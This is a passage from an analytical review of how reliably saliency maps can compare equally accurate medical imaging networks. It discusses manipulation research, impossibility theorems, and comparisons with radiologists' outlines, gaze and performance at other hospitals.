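Covering x₁ in a patient with both signs produces the same input as a patient who has only x₂. The four occlusion maps differ because the four networks would score such patients differently, so the maps here reveal a real difference that is absent from the test scores. But they do not show which network is better. At a hospital where x₂ is unrelated to the disease, Q's AUC would fall to 0.5 and P's would stay at 0.85. If x₁ were the unrelated sign instead, the reverse would happen.

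The blank map for max(x₁, x₂) is misleading because the output depends on both signs. Covering one sign has no effect when the other is enough to keep the output the same. SHAP avoids this problem by averaging over both orders of adding the signs, which gives each sign ½. But it also gives each sign ½ for min(x₁, x₂), so two networks can have identical SHAP maps for a patient with both signs and still disagree about every patient with only one.

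In real patients, two signs rarely coincide perfectly, but a test set may be too small to include any exceptions. If 1% of patients have only one of the two signs, a test set of 148 patients, the size Sigut and colleagues used, has a 23% chance of containing no such patients.

### Gradients that the data do not determine

P and Q belong to a larger family of networks with the output

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

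P has c = 0 and Q has c = −1. Wherever x₁ = x₂, the second term is zero, so all these networks have the same outputs and belong to the same Rashomon set. But the gradient is (1 + c, −c), which is (101, −100) when c = 100. More data of the same kind would not help determine c, because patients with x₁ = x₂ provide no information about it. Re Depaolini and Hasson call explanations "non-identifiable", meaning that good predictions do not determine them.

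Changing the saliency method does not remove the difference between the networks' maps either. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and occlusion also give (1 + c, −c) for a patient who has both signs.

On a new image, the network's output differs from P's by c(x₁ − x₂), so c matters only if the new image has x₁ ≠ x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are signs of a disease, a patient with x₁ ≠ x₂ will probably turn up. But they could be two border pixels that the scanner's software always sets to the same value. The maps of two networks could then differ greatly at those pixels without affecting any patient until someone changes the software. The maps alone can't distinguish these two cases, so one has to know how real scans vary.

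Noise in real data limits how large c can be. If x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of s in the data, the extra term c(x₁ − x₂) changes the output by about |c|s. With s = 0.001 and c = 10, the output changes by about 0.01, which would change few diagnoses, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (11, −10).

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) used this freedom to hide discrimination in a simple credit model. The model's weights were 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The paper included the applicant's taxes, which were always 0.4 times income, as a third input and added 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so the decisions stay the same, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender now seems irrelevant, although it affects the decisions as much as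 before.

Anders and colleagues also proved a general version for images. Suppose that realistic images vary in only d independent directions, far fewer than the number of pixels, D. Then for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that has the same outputs on all realistic images and a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D. If radiographs with 50,176 pixels varied in 500 directions, this limit would be about 0.01. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, so they also trained some. On three datasets of small images, they made the maps resemble the number 42. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 to the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

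Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient along the directions in which real data vary. In the two-sign example, the data vary only along (1, 1), so the projected gradient is (½, ½) for every value of c. This removes the arbitrary part of the map, but it also gives P and Q identical maps. That might suit a hospital that expects its patients to resemble the training data, but a hospital that doesn't could no longer tell from the maps that P and Q rely on different signs.

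Softmax allows another kind of freedom, even on unrealistic images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every class score sᵢ:

exp(sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + g) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of every class score shifts by the gradient of g. Suppose a network scores a scan 2 for glaucoma and 0 for healthy. If g is 50 times the brightness of one corner pixel, the glaucoma probability remains 0.88, but the gradient map of the glaucoma score highlights that corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same problem for Grad-CAM with an altered VGG-19. The altered network's maps highlighted the upper left corner when computed from class scores, but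 did not change when computed from probabilities.

When there are two classes, an easy solution to this problem is to subtract one class score from the other. This cancels g, so a map of the difference depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend that researchers who test maps by altering pixels record the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the class score.

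Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, manipulated the saliency maps of full-sized networks, including a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 trained on ImageNet. They trained the networks further with a penalty for any Grad-CAM map that did not highlight the edge of the picture. By their threshold, the manipulation succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 pictures for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2% for ResNet50 and from 74.4% to 73.7% for DenseNet121.

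In another version of the experiment, Heo and colleagues trained DenseNet121 to lower the scores of the pixels its Grad-CAM maps had originally highlighted most. To test whether the new network relied on different evidence, they altered pixels in the order of importance given by each map. Following the original map's order affected the old and new networks almost equally, while following the new map's order had less effect than a random order. The new network apparently still relied on the original regions, so its map misidentified the evidence it used.

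A second saliency method can expose some of these manipulations. For the ResNet50 whose Grad-CAM maps highlighted the edge, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation did so on only 0.8% of pictures. But for DenseNet121, plain gradient maps highlighted the edge on 92.1% of pictures, so a developer who compared them with Grad-CAM maps would have found that the two methods agreed.

A small change to the image can have a similar effect. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) left a VGG-16 unchanged and altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly notice. The outputs stayed almost the same, but the maps resembled those of unrelated photographs. They attribute this to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so it turns quickly where that surface bends sharply. On a circle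 of radius 0.01, for example, a step of 0.016 turns the gradient by about 90 degrees. Replacing each ReLU with a smoother function when computing the map reduced the curvature and largely restored the original maps.

Most of these results come from researchers who deliberately tried to change the maps. Dombrowski and colleagues needed a few thousand optimisation steps per photograph, and ordinary scanner noise would probably change the maps less. The results show how much maps can differ when outputs are equal, but not how much they differ after ordinary training. The experiments with retrained networks are better evidence on that question.

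### Saliency methods that depend on internal layers

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every possible input. A saliency method has implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same map. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME have this property, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), so do SmoothGrad and SHAP. Occlusion has it too because it uses only the network's outputs. (Methods that rely on random sampling need the same random draws for both networks.)

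Layer-wise relevance propagation does not have this property, and neither does DeepLIFT, a related method that traces differences from a baseline back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as a counterexample:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give equal outputs, because the values inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g.

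Grad-CAM also lacks implementation invariance. Suppose a network has one feature map, A, with one value for the lung and one for the shoulder, and its score is the sum of the two. For a scan with A = (2, 0), the score is 2 and the gradient is 1 at both positions, so the Grad-CAM map is (2, 0). Now add a second feature map, B, that is (0, 10) for every image, and change the score to

y = ΣA + 10 × ΣB − 100

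ΣB is always 10, so the new terms cancel and the score is the same as before for every possible image. But Grad-CAM gives B a weight of 10, and the map becomes

1 × (2, 0) + 10 × (0, 10) = (2, 100)

The highlighted region has moved from the lung to the shoulder, although the two networks would give the same result for every patient. HiResCAM gives the same map. Draelos and Carin guarantee that its values add up to the score apart from a constant, but here that constant is −100.

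In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered a VGG-16 network so that its Grad-CAM map was a smiley face for every photograph. Accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, a difference they attribute to rounding. In another version, the map changed only if the photograph contained a small sticker, so someone who checked the maps of ordinary photographs would find nothing wrong. Viering and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM useful for networks that nobody has manipulated.

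Uninformative maps can also arise without manipulation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a ResNet18 with added attention layers that classifies defects in silicon wafers. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the upper left corner of every wafer in all nine classes. The researchers checked for programming errors and concluded that the gradients caused the problem.

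Grad-CAM can highlight regions that a network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG-16 while keeping the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the output at zero, so the bottom 24% of each photograph could not affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions 87% of the time. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted objects in the unused strip.

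Gradient averaging again causes this, because it gives the unused part of a feature map the same weight as the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a simple CNN with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the unused part of the image is not black. Saliency maps computed from the last feature maps of a standard ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 also avoid this problem.

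Even methods with implementation invariance can give different maps if the networks take pixel values on different scales. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give equal outputs for the same image, though one takes pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gave different maps because 0 means black for the first network and white for the second. The maps matched when the baseline was a black image for both. A comparison of a ResNet-50 with a DenseNet-121 should therefore use the same baseline image for both networks, even if its pixel values differ between them.

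### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have two other attractive properties. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method with both properties can reliably show how the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

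One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Consider two functions that both start at f(0) = 0:

- The first rises to 1 at x = 0.8 and then stays flat.
- The second rises to 2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with a slope of −5, passing through 1 at x = 1.

Both get a score of 1. If x increases to 1.1, the first output stays at 1 and the second falls to 0.5. An output can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when the score is positive.

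The reverse problem matters more for two networks with different maps. Suppose a third function equals 1 everywhere above 0.8, like the first, but starts at −3. Its score is 4 instead of 1, although the two functions are identical for every input near 1. Similarly, two networks can respond in the same way to any modest change in a patient's scan and still get different maps, because they respond differently to the black baseline image, which is not a real scan.

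The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks. Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the feature's score satisfies

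specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting that the output depends on the feature when it does, and specificity is the probability of concluding that it doesn't when it doesn't. Each is measured on the model in the class for which it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the saliency map is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem describes the worst case, and saliency maps might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore used networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test whether saliency methods could tell if the output was sensitive to small changes in a pixel, and if raising or lowering the pixel would increase the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. So did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem does not apply. The theorem extends to groups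 of features, but the experiments tested only single pixels, so they do not show how well the maps work for whole regions of a scan, which are what interest a radiologist.

Narrower questions still have reliable answers. The plain gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, one can run the network on altered images. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit change in a feature, and we want to know whether any change up to δ alters it by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that n randomly chosen changes are enough for a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

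1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark on a radiograph.

Even more narrowly, a hospital can test whether this network's output changes when plain background replaces the marker. This takes two runs per radiograph, one with the marker and one without. The result applies only to that replacement, but it doesn't depend on a saliency method.

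### What disagreement and agreement imply

Suppose a ResNet-50's map of a radiograph highlights the lung, while a DenseNet-121's highlights the shoulder. If the maps come from Integrated Gradients or another method with implementation invariance, and the settings and image format are the same, the networks compute different functions. Their class scores must differ for some version of this radiograph, though perhaps only for a nearly black one. Grad-CAM maps, however, could differ even if the networks had equal outputs for every image.

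To conclude that the networks diagnose this patient for different reasons, we need evidence that their probabilities respond differently to realistic changes in the image. One could replace the shoulder with a normal shoulder from another radiograph. If the DenseNet-121's probability of pneumonia falls and the ResNet-50's does not, the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If neither changes, the shoulder may be irrelevant to both, or evidence elsewhere may be enough to maintain the DenseNet-121's probability, as in the network that outputs max(x₁, x₂). Replacing both regions at once would help distinguish these explanations.

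Poudel and Veksler's LIME maps do not meet this standard. Apart from sampling noise, differences between the maps show that the networks responded differently when parts of a CT slice were missing, but not whether the networks would respond differently to real patients.

Disagreement also does not imply that either network is unreliable. The maps of P and Q do not overlap, but both networks could rely on genuine signs of the disease.

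Agreement between saliency maps can also mislead. Two networks can highlight the same patch of lung even though one relies on its brightness and the other on its texture. If a hospital's marker predicts the diagnosis in the training data, both networks may learn to use it as a shortcut, and both maps will then highlight it.

Agreement can even make a shortcut more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the data contain a shortcut strong enough for both networks to rely on. A marker is a single small target, so let the maps agree 90% of the time if there is such a shortcut. Without one, the networks can choose among several signs of the disease, so let the maps agree only 60% of the time. If the maps agree, the probability of a shortcut is

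0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

These numbers are invented, but the probability rises whenever a shortcut produces more agreement than the disease itself does.

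## Comparisons of saliency maps with expert annotations and gaze

Agreement between two networks' saliency maps doesn't show which network is better. Comparing each map with a radiologist's markings can help choose between equally accurate networks, but only if localisation reflects what a network relies on. In that case, the network with better localisation should be the safer choice for new patients, because the lesion is part of the disease, while a hospital's marker or a scanner's brightness can change from one site to the next.

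### Chest radiographs marked by radiologists

For CheXlocalize, a public collection of expert markings on chest radiographs, two radiologists outlined ten findings. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings separately, and the overlap between the two sets of outlines served as a human benchmark. The study that introduced the collection used ensembles of 30 trained networks for each of three architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4). It tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on all three, and four more saliency methods on DenseNet-121 alone.

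Each map was scored by its intersection over union (IoU) with the expert outline of the finding and by its hit rate, the share of radiographs in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Both scores covered only findings that were present and that the networks detected. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower.

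The gap between the saliency maps and the radiologists varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, the maps' IoU was 76% below the human benchmark. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks had an AUC of 0.969, but the maps' IoU was only 0.16 and their hit rate 0.36. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps had more than twice the radiologists' IoU. This suggests that the two groups of radiologists disagreed about where consolidation ends, so expert outlines are not always a reliable reference.

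Size and shape explain part of the variation. The expected IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least. Some of this follows from how IoU is calculated. If a lesion covers a fraction q of the image and the highlighted region covers a larger fraction p, the IoU can't exceed q/p. A nodule that covers 0.5% of a radiograph has an IoU of at most 0.25 with a single cell of a 7×7 map, even if the cell contains the whole nodule. Radiologists can draw a small outline, which may be why the gap between maps and radiologists was also wider for small and irregular findings.

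The maps also had a higher IoU when the network was more confident, with a Spearman correlation of 0.29 over all findings. The CheXlocalize researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. But this analysis included false positives, which have an IoU of 0 because there is no lesion, so the correlation may partly reflect that confident predictions are more often correct. Among correct detections, confidence was positively correlated with the hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

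Arun and colleagues used the average of the expert markings from the training and validation images as a baseline that needs no network. Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all thresholds. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that is highlighted.

| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC |
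|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only one of eight methods to beat the average mask on either disease. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two other methods were statistically indistinguishable from the average mask, and the other four were worse. A map can therefore score fairly well just by highlighting the part of the chest where the disease usually occurs.

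XRAI's lead is also hard to attribute to what the network had learned. After Arun and colleagues randomised all of the network's weights, its XRAI maps still resembled the originals more than maps of different patients resembled each other. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients localised pneumonia better with the randomised network than with the trained one.

Overlap scores do not capture whether a doctor would find a map relevant, so Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, asked a radiologist to rate maps from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The maps came from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, applied to one Inception-V3 network, and covered 40 radiographs with cancer and 20 healthy ones. Most maps from each method scored 0, and the radiologist noted that the maps often highlighted clear lung or areas outside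 the lungs. It is unclear, though, what a good map of a healthy radiograph would look like, because there is no lesion to highlight and clear lung is a reason to call the patient healthy.

### Localisation in networks with similar accuracy

These results compare saliency methods with people more than they compare networks with each other. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Saeed and Rashid, 2026) bears more directly on the choice between two equally accurate networks. Saeed and Rashid trained six CNNs to detect COVID-19 on 910 chest radiographs and tested them on 195 others. VGG-19 and NASNet-Large each classified 185 correctly. VGG-19 missed nine patients and raised one false alarm, while NASNet-Large missed eight and raised two. Saeed and Rashid then measured how much each Grad-CAM map overlapped the lungs. The mean IoU was 0.305 for NASNet-Large and 0.0007 for VGG-19, whose maps often highlighted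 the corners and borders.

Saeed and Rashid conclude that VGG-19's predictions were "based on entirely non-clinical features" and recommend choosing networks by anatomical alignment as well as accuracy. The contrast is too large to be due to chance. If the lungs cover 30% of the image and a mask covers 10%, random placement would give an IoU of about 0.08, so VGG-19's maps must be tiny or systematically outside the lungs.

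But the lungs could be blank on these maps even if VGG-19 relied on them, because Grad-CAM omits evidence against a class. The network's only output is the probability of COVID-19, and if healthy lung tissue lowered that probability, the map would leave the lungs dark. Keeping the negative values, or covering the lungs and running the network again, would test this explanation. The maps don't establish that VGG-19 made no use of the lungs, but they are a good reason to test it before anyone uses the network.

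NASNet-Large's score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Saeed and Rashid used masks of the whole lung rather than the infection. A map can match these masks without highlighting any sign of COVID-19.

*Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* (Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao, 2023) used masks of the disease itself to evaluate nine networks trained to detect pneumothorax. Each network's localisation score was the average Grad-CAM score inside the lesion minus the average outside it. The two VGG networks had the lowest accuracy (83.2% and 83.7%) but two of the three best localisation scores (0.166 and 0.186). The three transformers were more accurate than the VGGs (84.4% to 86.2%) but had the lowest localisation scores (0.051 to 0.081). Across all nine networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and localisation is zero.

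ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 tied at 87.6% accuracy, with localisation scores of 0.162 and 0.183. This difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming 500 independent patients per network, because the scores varied widely between patients (a standard deviation of about 0.26). ResNet-101 was more clearly ahead on a second measure, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the lesion. Qiu and colleagues also saw a drawback of ResNet-101 in the example images, where its maps tended to highlight two separate areas and ResNet-18's only one.

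Localisation can also give little basis for choosing between networks, even when their maps differ greatly. Reguant, Brunak and Saha (2021), in *Understanding inherent image features in CNN-based assessment of diabetic retinopathy*, trained four CNNs to grade diabetic retinopathy and compared their Grad-CAM maps with expert-corrected masks of bleeding, deposits and other lesions. Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet both had an accuracy of 94%, and the maps of both covered more than 90% of the lesions on average. Yet their maps overlapped less than those of any other pair among the four networks.

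In the same study, the maps from the most accurate network, Xception (95%), missed about 60% of the lesions, while those from the least accurate, ResNet-50 (89%), missed the fewest. This may not count against the rule, because a map that highlights the entire retina misses no lesions, and ResNet-50 may simply have highlighted larger regions. Size also affects the study's finding that the maps had an IoU of about 0.12 with lesions and up to 0.75 with the rest of the eye. An IoU of 0.75 requires a highlighted region at least three quarters as large as the region it is compared with, and a highlighted region that big will have a low IoU with small lesions whatever the network relies on.

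### Comparison with human gaze

Eye tracking provides a reference without anyone having to draw outlines. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares saliency maps of chest radiographs with records of how long people looked at each part of the image. One of the networks was a Vision Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence and updates a running summary. The study measures similarity to gaze as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical maps score 1.

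| Network and saliency method | Accuracy | Similarity to gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, relevance propagation | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer with frozen layers, relevance propagation | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

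The least accurate network had the highest similarity to gaze. Freezing most of the transformer's layers also raised its similarity to gaze but lowered its accuracy. Because these networks were not equally accurate, comparing them does not test the rule directly, but it does show that a network can have high similarity to gaze and still diagnose poorly.

The Mamba maps had almost no correlation with gaze, which the study interprets as highlighting the right region with uninformative intensities. A simpler possibility is that the maps were spread over most of the image. If a person's gaze were spread evenly over 70% of a radiograph, a uniform map, which contains no information about the network or the patient, would have a similarity of 0.83. Comparing every network's similarity with that of a uniform map would show whether the Mamba result reflects anything more than diffuse maps. The saliency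 method also matters, since replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients, raised ResNet-50's similarity by 0.19.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* also compares the networks with each other. The maps of ResNet-50 and the fully trained transformer correlated at 0.70 on photographs of faces, where both resembled human gaze. On radiographs they correlated at only 0.22, and neither resembled gaze much. The study concludes that agreement between models is not a proxy for agreement with people. In these two examples, however, both kinds of agreement were higher on faces than on radiographs.

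The conclusion is still right, for a mathematical reason. If two maps have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the gaze map, their correlation with each other can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With r₁ = r₂ = 0.7, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so two maps that both closely resemble gaze may be uncorrelated with each other. Two identical maps can also both be uncorrelated with gaze.

Gaze is also an imperfect reference for diagnosis. A radiologist spends time on healthy regions to rule out disease and may recognise an obvious lesion at a glance. A network whose map matches the gaze record might therefore highlight places where the radiologist found nothing.

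### Reasons for a map to miss the lesion

When a map misses the lesion, the saliency method may be at fault. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained six networks to classify brain scans as showing one of three types of tumour or none. One of them was DINOv2-L, a large transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Its Grad-CAM maps placed only about half as much of their total score inside the tumour as a uniform map would. But when Asare covered small squares of 40 scans one at a time, the squares that most reduced DINOv2-L's output were on the tumour four times as often as expected by chance. None of the other five networks showed as strong a concentration, yet anyone who judged DINOv2-L by Grad-CAM would have rejected it.

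A low overlap score can also result from the measure itself. For EfficientNetV2-M, a CNN, Asare reports an IoU of only 0.076 between the tumour and the top 20% of the Grad-CAM map. The tumours covered 1.6% of the image on average, so the mean IoU would be only about 0.08 even if every tumour lay entirely inside the highlighted area. The low score is therefore compatible with maps that nearly always included the tumour. The maps were still imprecise, because the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in just 14% of scans.

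A map may also miss the annotation because the network relies on a valid sign that the experts did not mark. In the retinopathy study, the maps overlapped with blood vessels more than with any other structure outside the lesions. Graders of retinopathy mainly look for the lesions, but Reguant and colleagues cite research that links changes in small vessels to the development of the disease. If the networks detected such changes, favoring maps that match the lesions would penalize the networks for using good evidence. But vessels run through the entire retina, so any large highlighted region will include some of them.

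The remaining possibility is that the network relies on a shortcut, which the rule is meant to catch. But the map could look the same if the network used valid evidence elsewhere in the image and the saliency method marked the wrong place, so one still has to alter the highlighted region and run the network again.

A map that highlights the lesion may still reflect a shortcut, because a shortcut can be in the same place as the disease. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube inserted where the air has collected. If a network has learned to detect the drain, its map can fall inside the expert's outline even though the network would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Good localisation rules out a shortcut elsewhere in the image only if the map is faithful, and it cannot rule out one inside the outline.

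### Localisation and accuracy on new images

The rule would be useful despite these problems if better-localised networks were more accurate on new patients. Asare's benchmark contains the data for a small test of this, although Asare does not report one. On the original test images, the six networks had accuracies between 94.5% and 95.6%, and no two differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. On 1,675 images from a separate dataset, their accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%.

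The table compares this accuracy with localisation for five saliency methods. EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score. Each localisation score is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the tumour, divided by the share expected by chance, so a score of 1 is no better than a uniform map would get. The last row shows the rank correlation between each column and accuracy on the new images.

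| Network | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | EigenCAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 3.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 93.1% | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 93.0% | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
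| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 86.0% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 77.6% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Rank correlation with accuracy on new images | | | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.31 |

With Grad-CAM++, the rule would have picked ViT-L/16, which did best on the new images. With Integrated Gradients or LIME, it would have picked MedSigLIP-448, which did worst by a wide margin. None of the correlations is statistically significant, since with only six networks a rank correlation would have to be at least 0.89. The Integrated Gradients and LIME scores are also noisier, because they come from 40 and 20 scans, compared with 165 for the other three methods.

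Even the encouraging columns could mislead someone comparing just two networks. DINOv2-L had much lower Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scores than ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, but its accuracy on the new images was only 0.4 percentage points lower. ViT-L/16 and MedSigLIP-448 had nearly equal accuracy on the original test, and Grad-CAM placed 33% and 35% of their total scores in the outer border of the image. A developer might have rejected both networks because of these border scores, but one kept its accuracy on the new images while the other lost almost 18 percentage points.

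Of the 165 scans with expert masks, 159 had a near-duplicate in the training data or came from a patient who also appeared there. The localisation scores therefore come almost entirely from scans that resemble the training data, and the networks may rely on different evidence in less similar scans. Asare also trained each architecture only once, so the table can't be used to separate an effect of localisation from chance variation between training runs or from differences in pretraining.

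A stronger test would use dozens of networks with nearly equal accuracy, including several training runs of each architecture. The researchers would choose one saliency method and one localisation measure in advance, score the maps on patients whose images were not used to develop any of the networks, and check whether the scores predict the networks' accuracy at other hospitals. They should also score the average mask and an untrained network for comparison.

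## Tests for shortcuts and performance at other hospitals

Whether a difference between two saliency maps matters for patients depends on how the networks' outputs respond when the highlighted feature changes or disappears. Researchers can test this by editing images or by using images from another hospital, where the markers, scanners and patients differ.

### Pneumonia networks that identified the hospital

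In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They externally validated the networks on radiographs from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

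A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. If the test set had the same pneumonia rates as the full data, then in about 73% of pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it, the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A network can order these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

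A network trained to recognise the hospital did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH radiographs and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Its saliency maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but the example maps display only the strongest regions. In 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the last feature maps were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some of those cells may have reflected the token too, since each depends on a large area of the image, but covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital.

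To test whether the network's AUC depended on this shortcut, Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

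A network whose performance drops sharply at a new hospital may still perform better there than other networks. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop but also the highest AUC in Indiana (0.815, compared with 0.725 for the network trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai data). The Indiana data included only 39 patients with pneumonia, so these differences could be due to chance.

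A blog post about the same project, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, describes a shortcut that external validation could miss. Several heatmaps highlighted the word "PORTABLE", which appears on radiographs taken at the bedside. Doctors at many hospitals order these radiographs for patients too ill to get up, so the label may also predict disease at a new hospital. Another radiograph ranked at the 97.5th percentile for pneumonia, although its heatmap had negative values over the suspicious part of the lung and was highest along the lower edge of the image.

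### COVID-19 networks that relied on markers

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more extreme case. Developers had trained COVID-19 networks on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets of this kind, one with positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH, and another with both from the same region of Spain.

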